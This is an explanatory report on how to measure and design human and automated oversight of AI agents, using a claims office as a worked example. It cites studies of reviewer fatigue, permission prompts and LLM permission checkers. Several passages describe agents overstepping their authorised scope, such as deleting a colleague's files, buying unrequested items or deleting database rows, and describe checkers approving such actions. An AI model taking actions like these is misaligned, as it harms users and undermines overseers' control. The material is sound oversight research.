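The two handlers differ only in their cut-offs. A needs a lot of evidence before objecting and so overrelies on the agent, while B objects on slight suspicion and underrelies. If the manager urged A to be more careful, A's hits and false alarms would both rise until A's results looked like B's. Urging B to relax would have the opposite effect. Neither would get better at telling good work from bad without knowing more about claims or how the agent tends to behave, or seeing more of the evidence.

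*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for reporting the two quantities separately, because two designs of AI assistance can produce the same accuracy and the same rate of agreement while shifting people's cut-offs differently. Expertise in the subject did not prevent these shifts. The sign of *c* can have opposite meanings in different papers, so readers should check it before comparing published figures. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people are trying to detect good advice, so a negative *c* describes someone who tends to accept the AI's suggestions, the opposite of what it means here.

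The best cut-off depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. A handler should flag a claim when its warning signs are at least β times as likely on a wrong claim as on a correct one, where

β = (share of claims correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

In live work, 4% of the agent's small payments are wrong, a missed error costs $2,000, and wrongly overturning a correct payment costs $500. There are 24 correct payments for each wrong one, so β is 24 × 0.25, or 6. The test results put A's cut-off at about 2 and B's at less than a half, so both are too quick to overturn payments. If A performed in live work as in the test, each check would on average prevent $32 of losses, cause $48 of new ones, and use $20 of A's time. A's checks would therefore lose money, even though A's 40% hit rate is well above the 25% break-even rate.

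The answer changes if a flag sends the claim to a colleague for another $20 check instead of stopping the payment. A false alarm then costs $20, and β falls to about a quarter. After paying for both checks, the office gains about $10 for every claim A reads and about $40 for every claim B reads. These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the colleague is always right. Still, the office may gain more from B by changing what happens after a flag than by trying to change B.

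The test results are much less exact than this analysis assumes. A caught 4 of 10 errors, so the 95% interval for A's true hit rate is roughly 12% to 74%. B's interval is about 55% to nearly 100%, which overlaps with A's. Either handler's true d′ could be anywhere from about 0 to 2. Measuring one person's hit rate to within ten percentage points would take around 90 planted errors. Pooling the results gives the manager a more precise estimate of the group's hit rate. If 20 handlers face ten errors each and catch 40% of the total, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%, or somewhat wider because each handler's decisions tend to be similar.

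Small tests also produce perfect scores, for which *z* is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. False alarms get the same correction.

### What 36 programmers caught

Dissanayake and colleagues ran a seeded-error test with a coding agent, published in October 2026. Each of 36 participants had the agent write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a silent error and one had an obvious error. Participants had to run automatic checks before handing over their work. The silent errors passed these checks, while the obvious ones failed them and came with a comment exposing the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

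In the first round, participants fixed the silent error in 10 of 36 tasks (27.8%). After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second round. The errors varied greatly in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged classes held back to back. An office that tested its workers only with errors like the billing one would greatly overestimate how well they catch errors.

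Skill in Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so the claims office shouldn't assume that the people who use the agent most are the best at catching its errors.

Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed an error. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the silent error (34 of 43), they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was not noticeably more reliable after they saw their first-round results. Time was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes for errors that participants fixed and 5.8 for those they missed, but part of that gap may be the time it takes to repair an error once found. Participants' ratings of their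 own thoroughness were also somewhat informative. Sixteen people caught one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they caught.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the compulsory checks, but in 23 of those the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. To expose the billing error, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether they came to zero. A test with a cancelled charge would have seemed just as thorough but missed the error. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that revealed the error, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

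About 92% of participants did some extra checking in both rounds, so the improvement came from checks that were better targeted and better understood. It is hard to say how much of it reflects greater skill. One participant suspected "a trap in the questions" after failing a task in the first round, and checked more thoroughly from then on. The researchers scored whether people fixed the planted errors, not how often they objected to correct code, so scores could rise either because participants got better at spotting errors or because they became more suspicious of all the code.

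The result most likely to be quoted has the weakest support. Participants caught a silent error in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came straight after an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. This is limited evidence that a single correct result makes people less vigilant. The second figure comes from six people and the first from twelve, and the two groups faced a different mix of tasks, though the gap in catch rates remained after adjusting for difficulty. Even if the 11 tasks are treated as independent, the true rate could be as high as 41%. Across the whole experiment, people caught about 39% of silent errors before they had met an obvious failure and 40% afterwards. Dissanayake and colleagues call the drop after a correct task suggestive, and the evidence is not strong enough to base a schedule of reminders on.

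### Why a test flatters the people who take it

In the 40-claim test, one claim in four is wrong, compared with one in 25 in live work. This difference matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

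Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering that no target was present (*g* = −1.80). Their ability to tell whether a target was present did not reliably change (*g* = 0.13). Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias, so the first figure probably overstates the shift somewhat.

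If the same holds for claims, the d′ from a test is a better guide to daily work than the hit rate. Suppose A's cut-off rises by half a standard deviation once errors become rare. A's d′ stays at 1.03, but the hit rate drops from 40% to about 23% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 4%.

Reading a claims file is very different from looking for a knife in an X-ray, however, and the shift could even go the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items one at a time without being told whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. A handler who rarely sees a wrong claim might similarly start flagging trivial oddities. The office can check for a shift in either direction by running one version of the test with errors at their everyday rate,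 though that version will need many more claims.

People also work differently when somebody is watching. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Miyazaki in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall but left the prevalence effect in place. An announced test full of errors therefore probably shows handlers near their best. If they catch 40% of the errors in such a test, the manager has little reason to expect more during ordinary work.

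### Planting errors in live work

Airports deal with both problems by testing screeners during their normal shifts. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was a test. The system records the share of these images each screener catches. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass an image test before they screen again.

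Becker and colleagues tested the principle with students who searched for rare letters on a screen. In one block of trials, they planted extra displays that always contained a target. In their fourth experiment, the hit rate on the ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter that appeared in most of the planted displays. The rise from 66.9% to 69.9% for the letter that appeared in few of them could have been due to chance. In an earlier experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the planted displays. The planted displays helped even when students got no feedback on them, which suggests that they work mainly by making targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because people who don't notice a planted target can't learn from it that targets are present.

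There is less evidence from real workplaces. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection compared with airports that did not. But the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can check very little. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms. Planted errors are easier to justify for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it.

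Planted threats must also look real to measure accurately how well screeners detect weapons. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners found 34% of the images unrealistic in some way. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object. Others showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of planted threats on average, but if they recognised some of them as fakes, they would catch a smaller share of real weapons.

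The claims office could plant errors in the same way. If each handler checks 20 claims a day, one planted claim a week raises the share of wrong claims from 4% to about 5%, too little to make errors seem common. The system has to block the payment and the letter on every planted claim, and show the handler the result as soon as they flag the claim or let it through. After ten weeks the manager has 200 results from 20 handlers, enough to see how the office is doing overall. An individual handler would need nearly two years to meet 90 planted errors, so if the office set a pass mark for a few months of results, passing would depend mostly on luck. The errors should also vary, because handlers who are tested only on duplicate invoices will probably get better at finding only those.

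### Approval counts and other measures

Most offices already count approvals, but the count is nearly useless as a measure of scrutiny. A handler who approves 30 of the 40 test claims may have approved all 30 correct claims and stopped all 10 wrong ones, or may have approved all 10 wrong claims and only 20 correct ones.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right. The review found three competing approaches among measures that do. The traditional view compares the person's final decision with the correctness of the advice. In the appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, people first give their own answer, and the measure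 includes only cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. The dominance view also starts from the person's own answer, but it classifies every case by whether the AI's influence helped or hurt.

The choice can change the verdict on the same handler. Suppose handler C decides each of the 40 claims alone, then sees the agent's work and makes a final decision:

| Agent's work | C's first answer | Claims | C's final answer is right |
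|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right | 22 | 22 |
| Correct | Wrong | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

On the traditional view, C accepted eight of the ten wrong claims (80% overreliance) and rejected two of the 30 correct ones (7% underreliance). On the appropriateness view, C's relative AI reliance is 75%, because C adopted the agent's correct answer in six of the eight cases where C had been wrong. C's relative self-reliance is 40%, because C kept the correct answer in two of the five cases where C had been right and the agent was wrong. The agent misled C in the other three, or 60%. This is lower than the 80% overreliance because the appropriateness view excludes the five claims that C and the agent both got wrong.

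Those five claims still cost the office $2,000 each, so the traditional figure is the right one for estimating losses. The appropriateness view is better for deciding what to do about C. C knew the answer on three claims but gave it up, and didn't know it on five. C needs more confidence or more authority to object in the first case, and more knowledge of claims in the second.

Twenty of the 22 experiments asked for a first answer in this way. A handler who gave a first answer in daily work would have to decide every claim twice, and nobody would repeat several hours of an agent's work before looking at it. The measure therefore suits an occasional exercise on closed claims. Raees and Papangelis also point out that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, and that most of the measures assume advice is either right or wrong. But a refusal letter can state the right decision for the wrong reason,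 and a handler can rewrite half of it. To score work like that, the office would have to plant several faults in a letter and record which ones the handler corrects.

Researchers in AI, psychology and law who met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2025 looked beyond the individual reviewer. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report their proposals for measuring four things:

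- **The organisation:** its documentation, its costs and its overall success.
- **The overseers:** their knowledge, motivation, efficiency and mental workload.
- **The AI system:** how well it performs with and without oversight.
- **The tools that support oversight:** how easy they are to interpret and how well they help people detect problems.

For interventions, the seminar's summary suggests recording how long a problem takes to resolve and whether staff followed the agreed procedure. This is worth doing because participants in the programming experiment failed to fix the error in four of the 30 tasks where they recognised it. The summary does not rank these measures or define a good score.

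Performance with and without oversight is the hardest measure for the claims office to collect, because the manager would have to let a random sample of small payments go out unchecked, audit them later, and compare the losses with those on payments the handlers had reviewed. It is also the only measure that would show directly whether the handlers' reviews save more than they cost.

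## Choosing when the agent must ask permission

The manager of the claims office has to decide which actions the agent may take without asking. Errors go through unnoticed when it asks too rarely, but handlers who get too many requests may stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue.

An agent can ask permission before every action, or submit a plan and carry out all the steps once a person approves. It can ask only about exceptions, or send its requests to an automated checker, usually a second language model, which approves or blocks them in the person's place. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and also examined commercial agents. They found that commercial products tend to offer automated checking as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users cannot always control it.

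### Approving every action

To approve every action properly, a person has to read each request, work out what the action would do and judge whether it fits the task, all while keeping up with the agent. If the agent takes 12 actions to settle a claim and each handler oversees 20 claims a day, the handler gets 240 requests, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour day.

Many people admit they don't read every permission request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permission. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these are self-reports, people are probably less careful than the figures suggest.

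Others switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent do everything without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Likewise, a handler who sees "run settlement on file 3318" can give a sensible answer only if the prompt names the sum and the person who will get it.

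### Approving a plan

Approving a plan takes one decision per claim instead of 12, but that decision is harder because the handler has to predict how the steps will turn out. The plan "collect the invoice, check the policy, pay the repair cost" looks equally good whether the damp came from a burst pipe or from years of neglect, and the handler approves it before anyone has seen the evidence of which it was.

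*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. Taking part in the planning and execution helped people repair faulty plans and fix errors. It did not help them judge when to trust the agent, apparently because a wrong plan could still look plausible. It also took a lot of mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions and made the plan worse in some tasks. Today's models are much stronger and should produce fewer bad plans, but the bad ones may be harder to spot.

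A checkpoint partway through the task lets a person judge the plan against what the agent has found. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. When an agent made an error, they typically reviewed the run from the beginning, diagnosed the fault, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. An error at step 3 of 30 therefore wastes 27 steps if nobody looks until the end. The team used this pattern to calculate where checkpoints would save the most time, then tested those checkpoints with 48 people. Tasks took 13.5% less time than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the checkpoints. In the claims office, a natural checkpoint comes after the agent has gathered the documents and before it chooses a sum.

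### Asking only about exceptions

Someone has to define the exceptions in advance, and the person who answers has to interrupt other work and learn the context. The arrangement fails if the agent or its rules don't recognise an exception, because then nobody is asked. It can also fail after the agent has asked, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) showed in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve every action. For another, a model passed the routine actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting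 and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | Model refers exceptions | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules did worst because people mostly declined to make them. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked, they usually said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private information, only 10 of 35 people chose "never", which would have blocked every overreach without blocking anything useful. Yan suggests that the four categories were too broad, and that rules about particular amounts and recipients might be easier to commit to.

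The middle column bears on a common argument for asking less often, which is that people will pay more attention to the prompts that remain. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, yet people with 10 prompts blocked no more of them than people with 18. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) finds that oversight works best at a moderate number of requests, but it relies on a simulation whose model of human fatigue has not yet been fitted to real reviewers. Yan's sessions averaged about 11 minutes, hardly long enough to tire anyone, and involved no real money. Neither study tested whether fewer prompts would make people more attentive over a working day.

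### Leaving routine approvals to a checker

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detail about an automated checker, which it calls auto mode and built for its coding agent Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. A language model reviews everything else. It receives the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision.

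The checker model first gives a quick yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, it looks again and reasons at more length. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, this second look cut the share of actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. If the checker still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and turn to a person.

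With this arrangement, the user has almost nothing to do while the agent works, but more work is needed beforehand because the checker can enforce only limits that someone has stated or that it can infer. Its mistakes are also harder to notice than a careless human reviewer's, because the user never sees the requests it wrongly approves.

### Anthropic's case for the checker

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) explains why the company replaced most of those prompts. Users were approving 97% of them, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

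The company also ran a seeded-error test with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, and the testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. They blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A claims handler with 12 prompts per claim would reach the fiftieth prompt on the fifth claim of the day.

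Based on the published counts, using both, with a person approving whatever the checker passes, would probably have added little. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, the testers blocked 6, so the two together would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4%.

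On August 14, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, the company announced that it would also become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version of Claude Code starts in auto mode on every plan. Anyone who installs such an agent and leaves its settings unchanged has therefore chosen the fourth arrangement by default.

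### How well the evidence holds up

The 97% figure, like any approval count, proves very little. In the claims office, 4% of small payments are wrong, so a handler who never made a mistake would approve 96% of them. Anthropic itself says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The figure for plans is also hard to interpret, because people may reject a sound plan just to have the work done another way. Neither percentage can be compared with the share of requests that deserved rejection.

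Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which an agent gives directly to the computer. These users had decided to stop reviewing, so without a checker, their agents' actions would often go unchecked.

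The experiment avoids the problem with approval rates because every planted command was dangerous. But the testers had no stake in the project. Someone whose work is about to disappear would probably look harder at the prompt, even if being watched made the testers somewhat more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% should also be treated with caution, because each tester faced only one planted command and the two figures therefore come from different people. Those who had got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, and Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide, though, that none of these objections is likely to explain all of it.

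The comparison of real sessions is much weaker evidence, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of them with serious harm, so the modes are equally safe. If the safety systems flag 400 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, including all 24 harmful sessions in each mode, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%, almost exactly the published result. Anthropic does not report how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Users also choose their mode, and those who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

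Anthropic built the checker, commissioned the experiment and sells the product. It also reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. Willison (2026), a programmer who discussed the results in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant permission requests do not produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the checker still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

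Anthropic's earlier report gives a less favourable figure than 89%. The company collected 52 real dangerous actions that its agent had attempted while working for employees, and the checker missed 17% of them, about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, if a user said "clean up" about a set of changes, the checker might take this as permission to overwrite their history. The report calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure, and the August article still advises people to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

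The human catch rate of 13.6% doesn't contradict that advice, because the experiment measured people who were clicking through a stream of mostly harmless prompts. It did not test an expert who gets four requests a day, knows that each is doubtful and has time to open the file. The data justify taking people off routine prompts, but not off the rare, high-stakes ones, for which nobody has yet published a comparable test.

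### Telling the checker where the limits are

Automated checkers did far worse in an independent test in November 2026. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three coding agents on maintenance tasks whose instructions were vague about what the agents were allowed to do. In one task, the user asked for old experiment files to be deleted without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the checker approved. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%.

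In 132 of the 143 cases, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the checkers' miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%. The checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions, so the improvement was not just due to extra caution. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help. When the agents repeated all 384 task runs with the limits written down, none proposed an action outside them.

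The benchmark was deliberately ambiguous, and the added sentences came from its answer key, so they were more complete than a manager's rules will be. Two of the remaining failures still apply to office work. First, a checker given only a job's identification number could not determine whose job it was. Even with clear rules, the checkers missed 60% of wrongful job cancellations without access to the agent's earlier look-ups, compared with 4% with access. Second, Codex's checker sometimes rated an action as poorly authorised but allowed it because the damage would be small or reversible. A checker has to enforce a limit even when it rates the likely harm as low.

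### Reviewers over several months

Reviewers may tire within a session, and they may also become less strict over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviews came from 400 repeat reviewers over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the least experience to 42.4% in the tenth where they had the most. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

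Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' submissions were not getting shorter either. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than a well-founded rise in trust. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and all the agents they compared received updates in 2025. If those updates improved the code, it deserved more approvals and fewer comments. Reviewers were also far from rubber-stamping, since even at the end they withheld approval more often than they gave it.

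A follow-up on the same 400 people further weakens the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, confirmed the rise in approvals. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the follow-up found no decline in how varied, technical or constructive those comments were.

As people gain experience supervising an agent while it works, they also let it run without manual approval more often, and they interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Newcomers interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced people replacing approval in advance with watching and stepping in.

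That is plausible, though the figures leave room for doubt. Users who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the average newcomer from the start, and they may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrected something, while 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. It classed only 0.8% of the agent actions in its wider sample as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the claims agent emails customers every day. A handler can't undo a letter or payment by interrupting the agent after it has gone out.

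The company argues from these findings that rules should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. The evidence on fatigue supports not requiring approval each time. But the office has to make intervention possible itself, by delaying any action it can't undo.

### A scheme for the claims office

Suppose the office counts claims of up to $5,000 as small, and can sort them into plain and awkward ones as before. Its permissions might look like this:

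| Action | Can the office reverse it? | Amount | Who gives permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files, copying details, drafting letters | Yes, nothing has left the office | None | Nobody; the agent goes ahead |
| Requesting documents | No, but a needless letter does little harm | None | The automated checker |
| Paying a plain claim | Yes until six in the evening, then only partly | Up to $5,000 | The automated checker, with the payment held until six |
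| Paying an awkward claim | Only partly | Up to $5,000 | A handler |
| Paying a large claim | Only partly | Over $5,000 | A handler who sets the sum, and a second who approves the payment |
| Refusing a claim | Only if the claimant objects | Any | A handler; the agent may only draft the letter |

One small claim in five is awkward, so a handler with 20 claims a day gets about four payment prompts instead of 240. These prompts are worth answering even if handlers catch few of the errors. An awkward claim has a 16% chance of a $2,000 error, so under the office's checking rule, a $20 check pays for itself if it catches more than one error in 16. The testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% would be enough, but their 5% rate after 50 prompts would not. Plain claims have a 1% error rate, which is too low to justify the cost of a routine check.

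The manager should write the limits down for both the agent and the checker. For plain claims, the agent may pay only the policyholder or a firm whose invoice is on file, and only for causes of damage on a fixed list. The $5,000 limit applies to the total paid on the claim, since otherwise three invoices of $2,000 would each fall under it. Payment software can enforce the total without judgement. To check the other limits, the checker needs to see the policy record and the invoice, because an account number alone doesn't show whose account it is.

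The evening hold resembles the short countdown Yan suggests, during which the user can cancel a reversible action. It protects claimants and the office only if someone reviews the held payments, so one handler should have the job of checking a sample each afternoon. Awkward and large claims have the opposite default, and their payments don't go out until someone approves them. If the checker blocks the agent three times in a row on one claim, the claim goes to a handler.

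Salerno and colleagues recommend prompts that let people refuse one action without refusing the whole approach, so yes and no are not enough. A handler could then stop a payment because the invoice is wrong, or tell the agent that it has misread the policy and must start again. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. If a handler has approved ten awkward claims in a row, the software should not offer to approve the eleventh automatically. Only the manager should change the limits, after checking how those ten claims turned out.

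All of these tests used coding agents, so no published figure shows how well a checker would do on insurance claims. The office can find out by giving the checker the 40 closed claims it uses to test the handlers and comparing their results claim by claim. If the handlers catch errors the checker misses, the manager should look for what those claims have in common and send more claims of that kind to a person.

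## Showing the agent's work so that it can be checked

A handler who gets four payment prompts a day has time to open each file, but she can find an error only if the file shows it. In the 40-claim test, a specialist makes sure the evidence for every planted error is on the screen. Nobody does this in live work, where handlers see whatever the supplier chose to display.

### What the screen can show

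| When | Display | What a handler can check | What she can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Plan: the steps the agent intends to take | Whether the agent has understood the task | How each step will turn out |
| During the run | Live view: the agent's browser or files as it works | Whether it is working on the right page or document | The agent's reasons, and anything that happens while she looks away |
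| During and after | Step list: a record of each action | What the agent did, and in what order | The one step that matters among dozens that don't |
| After the run | Sources: the documents behind each statement | Whether the document supports the statement | Documents the agent never opened |
| After the run | Assumptions: choices the agent made where its instructions were silent | Whether she would have made the same choice | Assumptions missing from the list |
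| After the run | Final summary | The result | Whatever the summary leaves out |

A handler who finds an error also needs a way to act on it. She might pause the run, cancel an action that hasn't taken effect, or send the agent back to the step that went wrong. If the software offers none of these, she has to reject the whole run and start again.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that puts most of these displays in one window. Its agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. Before acting, it writes a plan in ordinary sentences, which the user can edit and must accept. Editing the plan lets users add things they know but didn't think to mention. For example, if the agent plans to look on Amazon for a Microsoft laptop charger, a user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official one can change that step. A plan written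 as a computer program could express more, but users would find it harder to read.

During the run, the plan becomes a list of headings with a progress bar. The agent's actions appear under each heading, and the software collapses them once the step is finished. A live view of the browser sits beside the list. The user can pause the run at any time. According to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, the user can also take over the browser to show the agent what to do. At the end, the agent gives a written answer with any files it has made, and the user can expand the collapsed steps or ask follow-up questions.

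Magentic-UI requires the user's approval before it takes an action that can't be undone. Developers label each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval, and scrolling never does. A language model classifies actions labeled "sometimes", such as clicking a button, case by case.

### What people missed in a full trace

Several of the same researchers then ran three studies of how well people could check this agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online basket, listing a cookery site's tuna appetisers, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Even with a person supervising, the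 result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

The errors were easy to overlook. One participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket showed only two. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three people noticed, but none got the right answer.

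The aquarium also has separate prices for residents of Washington state. The agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere, and only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. For a children's museum in the same city, the agent assumed that the family did live in the state. Visitors to the aquarium's website had to tick a box to claim residence, while the museum listed all its prices on one page. In both cases, the agent seems to have made the assumption that took the fewest clicks.

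Participants found the trace long and repetitive, especially when they returned to it after doing something else. Many focused on the final answer and opened the trace only if the answer looked odd. This habit doesn't protect against silent errors, such as a plausible estimate of a child's ticket price, because they don't look odd.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand and asked 12 people to judge whether the answer from a finished run was correct. Eight of them had taken part in the first study.

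- **The flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- **The citation display** explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- **The specification** listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, ticking those that the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For the price of a train ticket on a Friday, one requirement would be that the agent had searched only Friday's trains.

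| | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

With the specification, people caught more of the wrong answers without rejecting any right ones, so they were not just being more suspicious. However, the specification and the flowchart differed by only six judgements on wrong answers, and each display was used with a different set of tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The specification also took the longest to use, and some participants found that a list of requirements gave them too little information about how the agent had worked. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four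 for the flowchart and two for the citation display.

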